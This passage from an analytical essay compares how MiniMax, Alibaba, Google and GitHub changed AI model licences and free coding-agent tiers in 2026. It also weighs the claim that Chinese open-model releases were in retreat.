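Lee's main reason was the quality of other companies' hosting. MiniMax's name kept appearing on services where the model worked noticeably worse than the original. Some hosts had compressed it too heavily, others had formatted its input wrongly, and a few seemed to be running a different model. Customers then blamed MiniMax, and the careful hosts struggled to stand out. Requiring hosts to get permission lets MiniMax check each service first.

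This is a believable problem, because a host can save money on hardware by compressing a model, and customers can't easily tell. But the ban was far broader than the problem. It also applied to careful hosts, and to firms that ran the model only for their own staff and would know exactly how heavily they had compressed it.

Several users suggested relying on the trademark instead. MiniMax could let anyone run the model but allow only hosts that met its standards to sell the service under the name "MiniMax". This would target bad hosts more precisely, but MiniMax would have to find them and act after the fact, whereas a ban makes hosts ask for permission first.

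One user proposed a fully open licence for small users and a paid one for large companies, with a threshold such as 50 employees or 1 million tokens an hour. MiniMax later did something similar.

Lee also said that some people at MiniMax had not wanted to publish the weights at all, and called the licence "the best outcome I could get". Lee conceded that "modified MIT" had been the wrong name and said it had been changed, but warned that a mass backlash would strengthen the colleagues who opposed open releases. One user replied that an internal dispute was why people needed a clear licence rather than assurances from one employee.

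Money was also a factor, since Lee wrote of balancing open-source values with "business sustainability". *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, explains how open models can hurt the companies that make them. A company spends heavily to train a model and publishes it, hoping to earn the money back by selling access. Cloud companies that didn't pay for the training can then run the same model and sell access for less. The article names Volcano Engine, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud as companies that did this through cheap coding subscriptions.

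Alibaba's Coding Plan sold access to other companies' models, including MiniMax's, so Alibaba could undercut MiniMax's own sales. Lee didn't mention Alibaba, and the two companies may have had an agreement. But if Old Zhang's AI Learning is right about the motive, MiniMax's licence was partly a defence against businesses like Alibaba's, which makes it odd to treat the two companies' decisions as part of the same retreat.

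### The revised text and the licence for M3

Lee told users that coding with a self-hosted copy was "absolutely allowed and free", according to Old Zhang's AI Learning. MiniMax then added a fifth clause to the licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* reproduces. The clause permits personal use free of charge, including "self-hosted deployment for coding" and developing applications. It also permits non-commercial research and teaching by universities, researchers and non-profit organizations.

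The clause clearly covers hobbyists. Given Lee's statement, it probably also covers a freelancer who runs M2.7 at home and sells the resulting program, but the older clause on monetary compensation remains. A copy shared by 20 programmers on a company's server is hardly personal use, so the company would need to write to MiniMax, though Lee had said that companies wouldn't necessarily have to pay.

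MiniMax loosened the terms much further with its next model, M3. SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3* cites a technical report from June 2026, which suggests that M3 came out about two months after M2.7. The M3 licence lets a business use the model in its products if it displays "Built with MiniMax M3" and sends MiniMax one email. The business needs written authorization only if those products bring in more than $20 million a year.

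| Use | M2.5 | M2.7 at release | M2.7 revised | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby project on one's own machine | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Freelancer coding a paid program with a self-hosted copy | Free | Unclear | Probably free | Free, perhaps with label and email |
| Start-up selling access, $2 million a year | Free | Needs permission | Needs permission | Free with label and email |
| Host selling access, $30 million a year | Free | Needs permission | Needs permission | Needs permission |

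Users mostly welcomed the change. In a discussion on MiniMax's page for M3, several thanked Lee and the team for listening to the complaints about M2.7. One pointed out that the definition of commercial use was as ambiguous as before, since MiniMax had copied it unchanged. The license's opening sentence also still grants rights only for non-commercial purposes, although the conditions below it are plainly written for business use. The ambiguity matters less now because a small business that misreads the definition would only have failed to send an email, not broken a ban as it would have with M2.7.

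The M3 licence didn't automatically change the terms for M2.7. One user asked Lee to apply the new terms to the older model too, so that they could use it professionally. M2.7 could still be downloaded from MiniMax's page, which showed 908,553 downloads in a month. Many of those may be automated, as with Qwen Code's npm figures, but the restrictive licence hadn't deterred everyone.

### MiniMax and Alibaba compared

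MiniMax changed the licence for M2.7, which people can use at home at no cost to the company, though it may lose a sale. Alibaba ended a service that required it to pay for every free request.

| | Qwen's free tier | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withdrew | Free requests on its servers | The freedom to use its newest model commercially without asking |
| Who lost it | Everyone who signed in with Qwen OAuth | Hosts and other businesses, and at first perhaps programmers who coded for money |
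| Existing copies | Unaffected | M2 and M2.5 kept their own licences |
| Reason given | Managing free usage and costs, according to Sean's guide | Poor hosting by other companies, and business sustainability |
| What stayed free | The program, and the weights of Qwen's open models | Personal, academic and non-profit use of the weights |

The two decisions affected almost opposite groups. A student who used Qwen Code for coursework lost the free tier on 15 April, but could use M2.7 for free if their computer was powerful enough. The closure of Qwen's free tier didn't affect a hosting company's ability to run Qwen's open models and sell access to them, but the company needed MiniMax's permission to do the same with M2.7.

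The companies could also enforce their decisions in different ways. Alibaba could stop free use by having its server reject the login, which users had no way around. MiniMax can't switch off a copy of its model on somebody else's machine. If a business ignores the licence, MiniMax has to find out and then threaten to sue. That works best against hosts, which have to advertise what they sell. Ollama, a company whose software runs models on people's own computers, waited for a commercial licence before it offered M2.7 as a cloud service, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning.

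People who already had M2.5 could keep using it, and the poster on NVIDIA's forum suggested that the community try to reproduce M2.7's improvements from the older model. Users of Qwen's free tier had no similar option, because the tier gave them computing time on Alibaba's servers, which they couldn't save for later use.

MiniMax also retreated further from its decision than Alibaba did. It revised the licence after the complaints and offered much better terms with its next model. Alibaba had not reopened the free tier by November, although it gave away requests in Qoder. Part of the difference may be cost, since a company can loosen a licence by editing a file but would need hardware to give every user another 1,000 free requests a day.

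### How far Decrypt's argument holds

Closing the free tier is weak evidence that Alibaba was becoming less open, because it did not change what people could download or how they could use what they downloaded. Free inference is a poor test of openness, since companies with entirely closed models can offer it and a company that publishes every model may not run any of them.

Decrypt's argument is stronger on MiniMax. M2.7's licence was more restrictive than those of M2 and M2.5, and Lee confirmed that some colleagues opposed publishing the weights at all. Reporting by the Financial Times also supports Decrypt. Unnamed sources told the newspaper of similar pressure at Alibaba, where managers thought too many resources were going into open models.

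Old Zhang's AI Learning reaches much the same conclusion as Decrypt but chooses better examples. For Alibaba, the article cites the decision to keep the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus closed rather than relying on the free tier. It adds a third company, Moonshot, whose licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products to display the model's name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. That condition would affect very few companies. The article predicts that the industry will settle into three levels, with the best models closed, others available under conditions, and weaker ones fully open.

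Later releases suggest that Alibaba and MiniMax both wanted to charge large businesses while keeping small users. MiniMax set its threshold for M3 at $20 million a year, and Alibaba's August licence for Qwen3.8-Max has similar conditions. Neither licence is strictly open source. But Alibaba had never published a Max model before, and M3's terms were looser than M2.7's, so it was too strong to say that Chinese openness was "failing" in 2026.

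American companies have used conditions like these for longer. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Google has moved in the other direction. A user in the dispute over M2.7 recalled that Google released Gemma 3 under restrictive terms but chose the Apache licence for Gemma 4. The user thought the earlier licence had lost Google attention and that MiniMax would learn the same lesson. M3's licence is consistent with that prediction, although Lee's colleagues may have had other reasons to agree to it.

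### Google and Gemini CLI

Google made the decision most similar to Alibaba's. In May, it announced that Gemini CLI, the program Qwen adapted into Qwen Code, would stop serving free individual users on 18 June. Google moved them to Antigravity CLI, its newer coding agent.

The free tiers of Gemini CLI and Qwen Code had been very similar. When Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025, anyone with a personal Google account could make 1,000 free requests a day, with a limit of 60 a minute. Qwen Code had the same daily quota before the cut in April and had advertised the same limit per minute. Both programs were also open source, so people could keep them.

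Google made its announcement in May and gave users at least 18 days' notice, compared with about two days from Qwen. Google also directed users to a replacement of its own, while Qwen's closure notices did not mention Alibaba's comparable product, Qoder.

Gemini CLI's users had a worse fallback in one respect, because Google doesn't publish the weights of its Gemini models. They couldn't download the model they had been using or a closely related one, though they could still run one of Google's smaller Gemma models on their own computers. The blogger Ludditus, who had moved to Gemini CLI after losing Qwen, faced the end of a second free service about two months after the first.

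How much Google's users lost depends on the free allowance in Antigravity CLI. If it covers as much work as 1,000 requests a day did, they mainly had to learn a new program. If it covers much less, Google made a cut like Alibaba's but offered a replacement. The two allowances may be hard to compare, since converting a quota based on computing effort into requests requires knowing how long the requests are.

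Google's decision is good evidence that Chinese companies were not the only ones closing free tiers in terminal agents. It is weaker evidence about motive, because Google may have wanted to save computing power or just to stop maintaining two similar programs. It also gives Decrypt's critics only limited support, because Decrypt's claim was about a reputation for openness. Chinese companies had earned that reputation by releasing open weights, and Google's Gemini models never had it.

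### GitHub Copilot

Microsoft's GitHub changed its individual plans for the coding assistant Copilot in April, the same month that free access through Qwen OAuth ended. Copilot has a free plan, but its main individual plans are subscriptions, so the nearest equivalent at Alibaba is the Coding Plan, whose Lite version Alibaba withdrew that spring.

Copilot's case supports a more limited conclusion than Gemini CLI's. At least one large American company was also revising its plans for individual programmers at the time, so Alibaba's changes to its own plans don't need an explanation specific to China. Any company that sells coding help at a fixed monthly price has to deal with how heavily agents use it. But a change to subscriptions is little evidence of whether a company will keep funding access for people who have never paid, which Alibaba decided in April to stop doing.

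Neither American case is very relevant to MiniMax, which changed a licence rather than a service. The Llama and Gemma licences are better American comparisons for M2.7, because Meta and Google had to decide how much to let other businesses earn from models they had paid to train.
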